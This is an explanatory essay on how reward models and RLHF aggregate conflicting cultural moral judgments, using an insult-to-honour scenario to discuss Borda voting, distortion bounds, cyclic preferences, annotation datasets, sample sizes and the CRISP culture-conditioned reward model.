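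Language models make this worse because they paraphrase. If a generator writes ten versions of "rise above it" for every public answer, the elder reply wins many easy comparisons. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates. Someone has to choose how to measure similarity, and a measure based on wording could treat a firm public reply and a threatening one as near-duplicates because they may differ by only a few words.

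The result changes again if a system first replaces the labels on each pair with the majority's choice, as Halpern and colleagues say many prominent systems do. The public answer would then come first, because it beats each of the other replies by three votes to two.

### Whether the compromise is a defect

Someone who thinks a community's norm is whatever most of its members rank first will see the elder's victory as a mistake. The public answer is a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option in a head-to-head vote, but the reward model ranks it second. Nobody deliberately chose that outcome. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that preference training can amount to Borda voting even when its designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's views.

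However, all five annotators rank the elder answer first or second, while two rank the public answer last. The elder answer is probably also the better advice, since it is compatible with all three cultural logics. A rule that rewards broad acceptability will tend to select a good middle option where one exists.

The Borda rule selects middle options whether or not they are good. Halpern and colleagues report the classic criticism that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. "Talk to someone you trust" might beat all three replies and still be useless to the user. If the question were whether a brother may punish his sister, an answer halfway between the two sides would still harm her, and she may not be among the annotators.

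Borda voting also gives annotators who understand it a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If two of the three annotators who favour the public answer falsely rank the elder last, the elder drops to 5 points, ignoring rises to 4, and the public answer wins with 6. Exploiting this would take a well-organised group, but a dispute about honour might produce one.

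### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how badly a training method can serve a population whose members disagree. They measure this by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, for the worst-case population. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half the average utility they could have had. They handle the problem of scales by assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone shares the same β.

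Some loss turns out to be unavoidable. If each person judges one pair and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This comes to about 1.37 if β is such that people with the strongest possible preference choose accordingly 90 per cent of the time, and about 2.34 if they do so 99 per cent of the time. The proof uses a population much like the one in the pooling example. A small minority values one answer highly and the others not at all, while the majority slightly prefers any other answer. The group sizes are set so that every answer wins half its comparisons, so no method can tell which one the minority values.

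RLHF can do worse than this minimum. If training can move the policy any distance from the starting model, distortion is at most the square of the figure above, about 1.89 or 5.50 in the two cases. When a KL limit keeps the policy close to the starting model, distortion can grow exponentially in β.

Gölz and colleagues use an example with three answers to show how a single score can favor an answer that is useless to almost everyone. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, a popular answer that the starting model almost never writes. A tiny minority loves B, while everyone else gets a little value from A and none from B. Both A and B usually lose to C, but B's devoted supporters give it slightly more wins than A, so B gets the higher score. The policy can't move far enough from the starting model to write C often, so it ends up writing B. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem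 and always reaches the minimum. It uses no scores and looks for a policy whose answers would not lose on average to those of any other permitted policy.

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied with a more favourable analysis, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. The later paper analyses a version of RLHF that caps extreme scores, and traces the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model writes. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly as β × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequencies in the two sets. Without a mismatch, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant. The paper's plain-language summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch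 is extreme.

The two papers are compatible because Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open. For cultural norms, the practical question is how large the mismatch is. A developer who wants judgments on mediated apologies may have to write those answers by hand because the starting model rarely produces them, which creates the kind of mismatch described in the reply.

Low distortion also reveals little about which users lose. Suppose 60 per cent of users get utility 1 from the advice to ignore and 0 from the public answer, and the other 40 per cent the reverse. A policy that always advises ignoring has an average utility of 0.6, the highest any single policy can achieve, so it has no distortion even though 40 per cent of users get nothing. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) accordingly studies the loss for each person and group. Methods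 such as MaxMin-RLHF maximise utility for the worst-served group instead of the average.

### When no set of scores fits

Suppose a third of the annotators reason from each of the honour, face and dignity logics. From best to worst, the honour group ranks the replies public answer, elder, ignore. The face group ranks them elder, ignore, public answer. The dignity group ranks them ignore, public answer, elder, because it wants no third party involved. Two thirds of the annotators then prefer the public answer to the elder, two thirds prefer the elder to ignoring, and two thirds prefer ignoring to the public answer. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each annotator's ranking is consistent.

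Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, analyse an abstract example with the same numbers. To predict a two-thirds majority, a reward model must score the preferred reply ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the other. Three such gaps around the circle add up to about 2.08, but the differences between three scores, taken around a circle, always add up to zero. In this case, the best a pooled model can do is give all three replies the same score and predict an even split on every pair, as it would if people had no preference.

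More detailed inputs don't help with this problem. A reward model scores a list of features that a language model extracts from the text. If a feature recorded only whether a reply involves a third party, ignoring and answering publicly would look identical, and the model would wrongly predict an even split between them. A finer feature would separate the two and expose the circular preferences. Dong and colleagues prove that the loss in excess of the best possible prediction splits exactly into two parts, one for distinctions the features miss and one for disagreements that no set of scores can fit. As the features get richer, the minimum for the first part can only fall, and the minimum they derive for the second can only rise.

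The tests used synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester, Sushi and MT-Bench. The total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. These datasets contain no moral judgments, so it is still unknown how often real annotators form such circles over moral questions.

A reward model with limited features can contradict a unanimous preference. All five annotators in the Borda example preferred the elder to ignoring, and an unrestricted reward model ranks the two the same way. But Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that a score computed as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank a pair in the opposite order from every annotator. This can happen because the weights that best fit all the other comparisons may get that one wrong.

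### What changes when the culture is an input

The flattened gap and the circle both arise because the model's input doesn't identify who is judging. A culture-conditioned reward model can fit both groups exactly by learning a gap of +2.20 between ignoring and the public answer for the first community, and −2.20 or −4.60 for the second. It never has to average the groups, so it needs no common scale, and each of the three cultural logics gets its own consistent ranking. One function can therefore represent conflicting norms if it receives the group as an input.

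*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how much knowing users' types can improve average utility. When two equally common types of user want opposite answers, any policy that treats everyone alike achieves an average utility of one half, while a policy that knows each user's type achieves 1.

Two difficulties remain, and the first is disagreement within the group. If a community's members split 60–40 over the insult, the pooling arithmetic applies to them as it did to the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when group membership carries no information about preferences, conditioning on it doesn't improve the worst case. When nearly all members share a favourite answer that the policy can give, distortion within the group approaches 1. A culture label is therefore useful to the extent that it predicts what people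 prefer. Honour values followed national and regional lines only loosely in the surveys by Vignoles and colleagues, so a country name may be less useful than developers hope.

People also belong to several groups at once; someone can be Greek, female and over sixty. Training a separate model for every combination of K overlapping groups could require up to 2^K models. Brodkey and colleagues propose an algorithm that trains one policy with a guarantee for every group on a list fixed in advance. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. Coffee is an easier case than honour because one person's taste in coffee doesn't harm anyone else.

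The second difficulty is that the system may not know which group the user belongs to. The user in the running case hasn't said where he lives. If the model gives him a 60 per cent chance of belonging to the first community and 40 per cent to the second, its best estimate of the chance that he would choose ignoring is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.58, the same as the pooled model's. This is fine as a prediction, but to choose a reply the system has to weigh one community's gap against the other's, which again requires comparable scales. The assistant could also ask him where he lives.

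### Duties that no benefit can outweigh

Some moral conflicts arise within one person's values, so a culture label can't resolve them. Suppose the user believes that a son must never leave an insult to his mother unanswered, whatever else is at stake. Philosophers say that such a duty has lexical priority, meaning that other considerations matter only between answers that respect the duty equally, just as the second letters of two words affect their order in a dictionary only if the first letters match.

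A single score lets a reply make up for one fault with enough of another quality. If annotators often prefer a warm, well-written "ignore it" to a curt "go to the elder", the reward model learns that enough warmth can make up for neglecting a duty, but for this user no amount of warmth can.

The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that some lexical rankings have no numerical score. Suppose helpfulness and respect for the duty both vary continuously. A score would need a separate interval of numbers for each level of respect, to hold all the levels of helpfulness. These intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a fraction that no other interval contained. But there are more levels of respect than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

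The theorem constrains reward models less than it seems to. Answers have limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a score can represent any ranking of a finite list. For example, a developer could subtract a thousand points from every answer that breaches the duty.

Learning such a penalty from comparisons is harder. A gap of 10 points means that annotators would choose the breach about once in 22,000 pairs, and few datasets are large or clean enough to show this. If annotators choose the wrong answer by mistake once in a hundred pairs, the fitted gap is about 4.60, which a reply might make up by being charming enough. Even with a penalty of 1,000 points, a policy that breaches the duty once in every 2,000 answers still comes out ahead on average if its livelier style earns one extra point per answer.

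Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that a reward can represent goodness, or perhaps the strength of a reason, but not rightness. Rewards come in degrees, and so does goodness, since one action can be slightly better or much better than another, but "required" and "forbidden" don't. An action can still count as right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most reward, but then an action that narrowly beats the alternatives is as required as one that beats them by a wide margin.

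They also doubt that moral reasons are just numbers to add up. In one of their examples, someone breaks a dinner promise to save a drowning child. Saving the child is clearly right, but the rescuer still owes the friend an apology because the promise still matters. Likewise, if answering the insult would start a fight that his younger brother would join, the user may be right to let it pass but still owe his mother an explanation. A single score can show that ignoring the insult was the better choice, but it doesn't represent the duty that was outweighed.

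## Collecting moral judgments from several cultures

A culture-conditioned reward model can represent both an honour ranking and a dignity ranking only if people who hold each one have supplied labels. Public datasets contain very few labels from the societies that score highest on honour values.

### Whom to ask

The obvious dataset to start with is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then talked to language models about topics of their own choosing and rated the answers. The dataset holds 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many about contested matters such as abortion and religion. *PRISM-X* (2026), a paper on personalised training, still relied on PRISM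 and states that few datasets have the necessary features.

Of the participants in PRISM, 42 per cent were born in the United States or the United Kingdom. Of the 50 born in the Middle East, 47 came from Israel, two from Türkiye and one from Kuwait. In the adult survey by Vignoles and colleagues, the region with the highest honour scores consisted of Türkiye, Lebanon, Egypt, Tunisia and the Turkish Cypriot community. Only two PRISM participants were born in any of these places, and neither lived there.

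The recruitment rules explain much of this. Participants had to be fluent in English and live in the country where they were born, because Kirk and colleagues did not want a sample full of expatriates. Among Prolific's workers, everyone in Africa who met these rules was in South Africa. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) later used PRISM to train reward models for single countries. Outside the United States and the United Kingdom, only seven countries had enough participants: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

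The Community Alignment dataset is much larger, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected it in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, so it has no annotators from the Middle East or North Africa. Some communities in Brazil and India may well hold strong honour norms, but Vignoles and colleagues surveyed neither country, and a country label would not identify those communities.

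Such people can be reached. Vignoles and colleagues surveyed 1,992 adults in their five Middle Eastern and North African samples, as well as 818 students in Türkiye, Lebanon and Egypt. However, these participants rated general statements about honour and did not compare an assistant's answers.

The results depend on which people are chosen within each country, as well as on which countries are chosen. Kirk and colleagues tested this by letting small groups of participants pick their favourite model, then measuring how well that model suited everyone else. In the American sample, groups of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the population less well than those picked by representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants tended to pick models that suited the population as a whole better than the representative groups' picks, but suited people who were not white less well.

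An overall average can completely hide this kind of mistake. Suppose four in five women in a town prefer the elder reply to the public answer, but only one in five men do. Wu and Bodhwani use the same figures to show that a model that swapped the two groups' preferences would still predict the correct overall split of 50–50.

The sample of women therefore needs to be large enough to analyse separately. The insulted person in the running case is a woman, as are most victims of honour-based violence. Women and men gave similar answers to the general statements in the survey by Vignoles and colleagues, but they might still disagree about what a son or a daughter should do. Ethnic and religious minorities need their own samples because a survey of the majority provides no evidence about them.

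Researchers often exclude emigrants on purpose. A Turkish man in Berlin may have Turkish and German neighbours who expect different things of him, and his idea of what people expect in Türkiye may date from the year he left. For the same reason, a developer can't replace a sample in Türkiye with Turkish speakers in London, although they would be much easier to recruit.

### What to ask

An annotator looking at the three replies to the insulted user could answer any of these questions:

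- Personal endorsement: "What do you think this man should do?"
- Perceived norm: "What would most people in your neighbourhood think he should do?"
- Assistant preference: "If you had written this message, which reply would you want from an AI assistant?"

Suppose the annotator is a woman who runs a shop in a Turkish town. She knows that most of her neighbours would expect the man to answer the insult on the spot, and that they would think least of him if he let it pass. She herself thinks that going to the elder is wisest and that a public quarrel would be the worst outcome. From an assistant, though, she would want the advice to ignore the insult, because a program that knows neither family should not be setting anything in motion. These are the labels she would give:

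| Pair of replies | Perceived norm | Personal endorsement | Assistant preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public answer or elder | Public answer | Elder | Elder |
| Public answer or ignore | Public answer | Ignore | Ignore |
| Elder or ignore | Elder | Elder | Ignore |

No pair gets the same label under all three questions. If the instructions ask only for "the better answer", each annotator will silently choose one of these questions, and some of the apparent disagreement between cultures may come from annotators answering different questions.

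PRISM offers some evidence that the difference matters in practice. Before the conversations, participants rated how important it was to them that an AI system be factual, creative, safe and so on. Afterwards, they rated their preferred model on the same qualities and said how much each had influenced their choice. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the earlier and later ratings, though they warn that the task's design may be partly responsible.

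The question about the assistant is closest to what a reward model has to predict. The other two provide information that the model's labels leave out, and comparing their answers shows whether people privately hold the norm they attribute to each other. A survey can ask all three with little extra work for annotators who have already read the replies, as long as it varies the order of the questions and records the answers in separate fields.

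The perceived-norm question has to name a group, since "most people in your neighbourhood" and "most people in your society" may have different expectations. The answers are estimates. Vignoles and colleagues treat participants as informants about the place they live in, and note that an informant's view of what others value need not be statistically accurate. For the assistant question, the designer has to decide whose place the annotator should take, because the mother and her son might want different replies.

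None of these questions helps if all the replies to choose from are similar. Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens, using 60 everyday requests and 21 language models. They sorted answers along two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey: traditional against secular-rational values, and survival values (an emphasis on economic and physical security) against self-expression. When they drew four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional answer only 15 per cent of the time on average, and a survival answer 30 per cent of the time. But the 15,000 people they surveyed separately in the same five countries differed widely in the values they preferred.

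To fix this, they asked one model to write four replies together that represented diverse values, which raised the figures to 60 and 53 per cent. They then trained models to favour one set of values, using either ordinary answers or the deliberately varied ones. Models trained on ordinary answers beat the originals only slightly more often than chance, while those trained on varied answers won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Because GPT-4o supplied the training labels and judged the results, this shows that variety makes a preference easier to learn, but not that people would like the trained models.

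For honour norms, a general request for diverse values may still never produce a reply that suggests a mediated apology. A developer can request one explicitly, using the response entry of the written norm. This adds to the mismatch that Oko and colleagues warned about, but without such replies nobody can choose one in which the elder mediates.

### Surveys and norm collections

Other sources are often listed beside PRISM as cultural data, though their labels record answers to different questions. The World Values Survey tracks people's beliefs and values around the world. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from 353 questions in the survey's seventh wave and 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. A typical question is whether sex between unmarried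 adults is morally acceptable. Respondents gave their own moral views and were not thinking about AI. The dataset includes answers from Türkiye but averages them by country, so it can't show whether Turkish women and men disagree.

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one, a guest in Egypt finishes everything on his plate to show his appreciation. The correct label is that this was not acceptable, because leaving a little food signals abundance. GPT-4-turbo wrote the stories from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource based on interviews with community members. Workers from the United States, Mexico and India checked 300 items, mainly for whether they matched the Atlas, so the process did not require an Egyptian to confirm the rule about the plate.

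For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had five annotators per region, selected by nationality and by where they lived before the age of 18, check questions about 45 countries and regions. One question was what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). The researchers kept a question only if at least four of the five annotators agreed on an answer. This rule is sensible for a test of knowledge, but in a collection of moral judgments it would remove many of the questions on which a community is divided.

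| Source | Size | Where | What the label records | Respondents from the five high-honour samples' societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people, 8,011 conversations | 75 countries of birth | How good a participant found an answer | 2 by birth, none by residence |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people, 233,319 comparisons | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India | Which of four answers an annotator preferred | None |
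| GlobalOpinionQA | 2,556 survey questions | Many countries, as national averages | Mostly respondents' own opinions | Includes Türkiye; gives shares, not individuals |
| NormAd | 2,633 stories | 75 countries | Whether behaviour fits written etiquette | None; a language model wrote the stories |
| CulturalBench | 1,696 questions | 45 countries and regions | What local people say is customary | Five annotators for each region covered |
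| Vignoles and colleagues, adult survey | 5,471 people | 14 societies | Own honour values and perceived norms | 1,992 |

NormAd, CulturalBench and GlobalOpinionQA don't show which reply people want after an insult. NormAd and CulturalBench can still help with writing realistic scenarios, and GlobalOpinionQA can help check whether a new sample's opinions resemble those of its country.

### Language and rating scales

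About 99 per cent of the text in PRISM is in English. Requiring fluency in English changes who answers, since people who are comfortable in the language may also be younger, richer or more educated than their neighbours. Even Vignoles and colleagues surveyed their Lebanese participants in English. Community Alignment relies less on English, with 66 per cent of its comparisons in other languages.

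Translation can change a moral question without anyone noticing. Turkish uses *namus* for honour tied to sexual conduct and *şeref* for honour as public standing, so a translator who chooses *namus* in a question about an insult turns it into a question about chastity. A translator might also render "Answer him publicly" as "confront him", which some readers would take as an invitation to fight.

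Vignoles and colleagues had native speakers translate the material into the other languages in their survey. Other people fluent in both languages reviewed the translations, and the teams consulted more people when they disagreed. Durmus and colleagues used a language model to translate their questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, then had native speakers check the output. For the insult case, it would also help to ask a few local readers to describe in their own words what the man does in each reply, and to revise the translation if some say he throws a punch.

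People also use rating scales differently, even in the same language. Some tend to agree with any statement, and some avoid the ends of a scale. Suppose one community rates the public answer at 90 out of 100 and ignoring at 20, while another of the same size rates the public answer at 45 and ignoring at 60. The average gap is (70 − 15) / 2, or 27.5 points in favour of the public answer, even though each option is preferred by one of the two communities. The first community may care more, or its members may be more willing to use the ends of the scale.

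Comparing each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings partly corrects for differences in how people use a rating scale. In PRISM, participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the number. A developer can convert those scores into preference pairs, but the conversion discards how strongly people feel, which the slider was meant to record. Kirk and colleagues, who created PRISM, concede that it might have been better to make participants rank the answers, or to collect both ratings and rankings. Vignoles and colleagues kept the ratings but added a term for response style to their statistical model. Both methods still require a separate test of measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in each group.

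### How many people to ask

Suppose 65 per cent of a community prefers the elder reply to the public answer. To tell this from an even split, the 95 per cent confidence interval around the observed share has to exclude 50 per cent. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so if the observed share is also 65 per cent, the number of annotators needed is

n = (1.96 / 0.15)² × 0.65 × 0.35 ≈ 39

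A study with 39 annotators would still miss the preference about half the time, because about half of all such samples would happen to show a share below 65 per cent. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, called 80 per cent power, which requires

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / 0.15]² ≈ 85

Existing datasets have far too few annotators per prompt for this. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has a single annotator. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators, which Zhang and colleagues present as a first for a general preference dataset. With ten annotators, a standard two-sided test could rule out an even split only if at least nine agreed. In a community divided 65–35, that would happen about 9 per cent of the time.

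The five-person check in CulturalBench would work less well on a moral question that divides a community. If the community is split evenly over a yes-or-no question, at least four of five annotators will agree by chance 37.5 per cent of the time, and the data will then record one half's opinion as the local norm.

The figure of 85 is for one group and one pair of replies. Showing that a community where 65 per cent prefer one reply differs from another where 50 per cent do takes about 170 people in each. Separate samples of women and men in three communities would require 510 annotators (6 × 85), or 1,530 if each person answers only one of the three questions, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. A reward model can learn from fewer people per prompt by combining many prompts, but then nobody can check from the labels alone whether its prediction for this insult is right.

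The annotators also have to be independent. The median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, which reveal a lot about that person but can't replace judgments from 67 people. Relatives and classmates also tend to give similar answers. If a researcher recruits in households of five and the correlation between members' answers is 0.2, the required number of annotators rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, from 85 to 153. Adding annotators can't correct a biased method of recruitment. A thousand English-speaking students in Cairo would give a very precise estimate of that group's views, which other people in Cairo may not share.

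### What a language model can label

Recruiting 510 people is expensive. A language model can produce as many labels within hours, and it can do some of the labelling reliably. Zhang and colleagues wrote answers to express particular values, and GPT-4o picked the answer closer to a given value 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the language and the value. A developer could use a model to check that a set of replies includes both an elder reply and a public one, or to find near-duplicates. People can verify these labels by reading the text.

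Only the people in a Lebanese town can report whether most of them prefer the elder reply. Durmus and colleagues asked a language model how someone from Russia would answer the question about sex between unmarried adults. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9 per cent, but only about 31 per cent of Russian respondents had chosen that answer. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5 per cent, compared with 42.1 per cent of respondents. Americans had called such sex unacceptable about as often as Russians had. A reward model trained on the language model's answers would have learned a stereotype of Russians.

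That was a 2023 model, and a current one may do better. But a developer can only find out by comparing its answers with those of real respondents, and there are none for the insult case. Asking the model 85 times wouldn't help, because the errors would repeat. Synthetic labels, such as those Yuan and colleagues made from written norms, are useful for teaching a reward model the content of a norm, but as Wu and Bodhwani argue, a synthetic persona is not equivalent to a measured population.

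### What to store with each label

Some older datasets record too little about their annotators to be reused for this purpose. According to Zhang and colleagues, the widely used HH dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons has 169,352 labels from 115 annotators but doesn't record who gave which. Researchers therefore can't separate the labels by community.

Each label should be stored with a code for the annotator, the exact question and its language, and all the replies shown, in order. The annotator's profile should include age, gender, where they grew up, where they live now, and how they describe their own community. PRISM's participants described their ethnicity in 264 different ways. Kirk and colleagues first had GPT-4-turbo sort these descriptions into categories, but it put answers such as "american" under "white". Two of the researchers therefore checked every category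 by hand, which they could do only because they had kept the original words.

A short reason for each judgment is also worth storing. Community Alignment includes one for 44 per cent of its comparisons. Two annotators who answer "Ignore it, because he might get hurt" and "Ignore it, because insults don't matter" give the same label, but only the second is likely to give the same advice when the man faces no danger.

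Annotators also need a way to reject every reply. Chiu and colleagues let their annotators answer that no option was correct or that they didn't know. An option such as "none of these is acceptable" is especially valuable in a moral dataset. If two replies both tell a brother to punish his sister, an annotator who is forced to choose one can't record an objection to both.

A detailed profile can also put the annotator at risk. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, but one of only two participants born in Türkiye might still be recognisable from age, gender, religion and a few sentences about their values. In some countries they did not balance the sample by gender because so few people were eligible that doing so would have compromised privacy. Being recognised could be dangerous for someone who has said that a neighbour's honour killing was murder. Researchers may therefore have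 to keep full profiles private and publish only broad categories, even though this would limit how much of the work other developers could check.

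## Training a reward model that is told the culture

Developers who want to train a culture-conditioned reward model have very few moral judgments from honour cultures to train it on. Three recent methods try to work around this shortage. CRISP replaces annotators with a language model that checks answers against a written norm. SCPO trains a separate reward model for each country and concentrates on the labels that a general reward model fails to predict. Think-as-Locals trains a language model to write down cultural criteria before it judges, on the theory that the model already contains a good deal of information about other cultures but uses it poorly.

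### CRISP: from a written norm to a score

Yuan and colleagues started with 1,636 written norms, of which 725 came ready-made from NormAd. A language model extracted the other 911 from quiz questions and their correct answers, 734 from CulturalBench and 177 from FORK, a small test of food customs.

Another language model, GPT-5.5, then turned each norm into up to three scenarios, varying the time, the place and the relationships between the people. Each scenario had to make the norm relevant without stating it. For example, the scenario for the German norm that people open a gift when they receive it takes place at a workplace farewell.

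A second copy of GPT-5.5 answered each question without access to the norm. A third copy, which had the norm, checked whether the answer followed it and whether the scenario revealed it. Scenarios that failed were revised, and those that still failed after five rounds were discarded. The final dataset contains 4,192 scenarios from 19 cultures, including the 222 in the test set, NormCompass.

A scenario is therefore kept only if GPT-5.5 can infer the norm from the clues, which could exclude customs the model hasn't learned. Only ten of the 1,629 norms left after removing duplicates lost all their scenarios, so the loss is small for customs that already appear in published collections. Newly recorded norms, such as one from a single Lebanese town, might be dropped more often.

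To produce labels, Yuan and colleagues had ten language models answer every question, and generated further answers to fill gaps in the range of quality. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated each answer against the written norm. An answer gets 5 if it clearly recommends an action that fits the norm, 3 if it is mixed or too vague to tell, and 1 if it recommends the opposite. Two answers to the same question with different ratings become a preference pair, and the reward model is fitted to these pairs with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The trained reward model receives the culture's name but not the norm, so it has to learn the norm from the pairs during training.

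For the insulted user, the labels would depend entirely on how someone had written the norm. If that person wrote that a son must answer visibly when a man insults his mother in front of others, the public reply and the elder reply might both get 5 and ignoring the insult 1. If they wrote that a sensible man lets insults pass, the ratings would reverse. People in the culture who disagree with the written norm could not affect the result.

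The rating instructions also penalise caution. Suggesting that someone check local customs doesn't count as a solution, and an answer that leaves the main decision open can get at most 3. This makes sense in a test where the culture is given, but a policy trained on such ratings learns to give a definite answer. The user in the running case has not said where he lives, and an assistant that asked him would probably score badly.

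The 19 cultures include Iran, with 81 norms, and Saudi Arabia, with 63, but none of the five societies in the highest-scoring region of the honour survey by Vignoles and colleagues. The three sources mostly record customs such as tipping and table manners. CRISP is therefore evidence about a technique that researchers could apply to honour norms but have not yet tested on them.

### What the CRISP score does to a policy

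Best-of-N gives the gentlest test of a reward model, because the policy stays the same. Yuan and colleagues compared theirs with seven general reward models on two tests. GPT-5.6 Sol grades NormCompass on the same scale as the training answers. CultureForest, which two of the same researchers helped to build, uses a different verifier that checks each answer against three related norms and decides whether it satisfies, violates or doesn't touch them. Here are the results for both sizes of CRISP and for two of the general models:

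| Reward model that picks the answer | Parameters | NormCompass, best of 8 | NormCompass, best of 16 | CultureForest, best of 8 | CultureForest, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random pick) | – | 3.60 | 3.60 | 56.93 | 56.93 |
| CRISP, small | 0.6 billion | 3.84 | 3.87 | 58.66 | 58.89 |
| CRISP, large | 4 billion | 3.89 | 3.92 | 59.54 | 60.23 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 4 billion | 3.70 | 3.71 | 56.01 | 55.37 |
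| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 3.82 | 3.83 | 55.95 | 55.44 |

On NormCompass, the large general model comes within a tenth of a point of CRISP. On CultureForest, all seven general models do worse than a random pick, and worse still when choosing from sixteen answers instead of eight. Their scores must reward some quality that tends to go with breaking the norm, and a larger set of answers is more likely to include one with more of that quality.

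Yuan and colleagues then trained three policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Each policy writes eight answers to a scenario, the reward model scores them, and training makes the answers that score above their average more likely. GRPO compares only answers to the same scenario, so it matters little that scores for different cultures have no common zero point.

Some runs also used "norm grounding supervision". A separate model receives the written norm, the answer and the policy's stated reasons, and estimates the probability that the reasons are based on that norm. The training reward is the CRISP score plus a fraction of this probability, so a policy can be rewarded for giving the right reason as well as for choosing the right action.

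| Training reward | Qwen3-4B, NormCompass | Qwen3-4B, CultureForest | Qwen3-8B, NormCompass | Qwen3-8B, CultureForest | DeepSeek 7B, NormCompass | DeepSeek 7B, CultureForest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.27 | 56.18 | 3.71 | 60.07 | 2.29 | 39.93 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 3.52 | 23.96 | 3.60 | 29.39 | 2.77 | 31.92 |
| CRISP | 3.69 | 57.60 | 3.95 | 60.08 | 3.02 | 51.79 |
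| CRISP and norm supervision | 3.86 | 60.28 | 4.01 | 58.75 | 3.09 | 53.72 |

CRISP improved all three policies on NormCompass. On CultureForest, the weakest policy gained almost 12 points and Qwen3-8B gained nothing. Adding norm supervision to CRISP usually raised scores a little further. The exception was Qwen3-8B on CultureForest, where the score fell because more answers broke the required output format. Among correctly formatted answers, it scored 61.24, slightly above the 60.87 for CRISP alone.

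Training on scores from Skywork, the general reward model, produced a much more worrying result. Qwen3-4B rose from 3.27 to 3.52 on NormCompass but fell from 56.18 to 23.96 on CultureForest. Formatting doesn't explain the drop, since correctly formatted answers scored only 24.29. A developer who ran only NormCompass would have concluded that the general reward model worked.

The same Skywork model had done less harm in best-of-N, where picking from sixteen answers lowered the score by only about a point and a half. Best-of-N can only choose among answers the policy already writes, while reinforcement learning can move the policy toward answers it would hardly ever have written, so a small flaw in the reward can do much more harm.

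This can happen even when the model doing the scoring has the written norm. Yuan and colleagues also tried a reward that combined ratings for cultural fit, social fit and politeness. A small language model gave all three ratings, and it had the written norm when it rated cultural fit. With that reward, Qwen3-4B's score on CultureForest fell to 24.52. Either the small model judged badly or the points for politeness outweighed the points for the norm.

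Politeness also seems to mislead general reward models more directly. For 71 of the NormCompass scenarios, Yuan and colleagues prepared three equally fluent answers: one that follows the norm, one that leaves out the decisive action, and one that does the opposite. The general models were fairly good at choosing the right answer over the vague one, but much less reliable at choosing it over the opposite one. At the German farewell, they favoured thanking everyone warmly and opening the present later in private, while CRISP favoured opening it in front of the group. A general reward model may well prefer "Rise above it" as an answer to an insult for its gracious tone, regardless of what the neighbours think.

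### When the labels and the test come from the same model

GPT-5.6 Sol produced both CRISP's training labels and the NormCompass grades, so any bias in its judgments, such as one toward decisive advice, could raise CRISP's NormCompass score.

Yuan and colleagues checked the grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, against two human annotators, who rated 100 answers on the same five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.70 between the annotators and 0.73 between the annotators and GPT-5.6 Sol. So the language model applies a written norm about as consistently as a person does.

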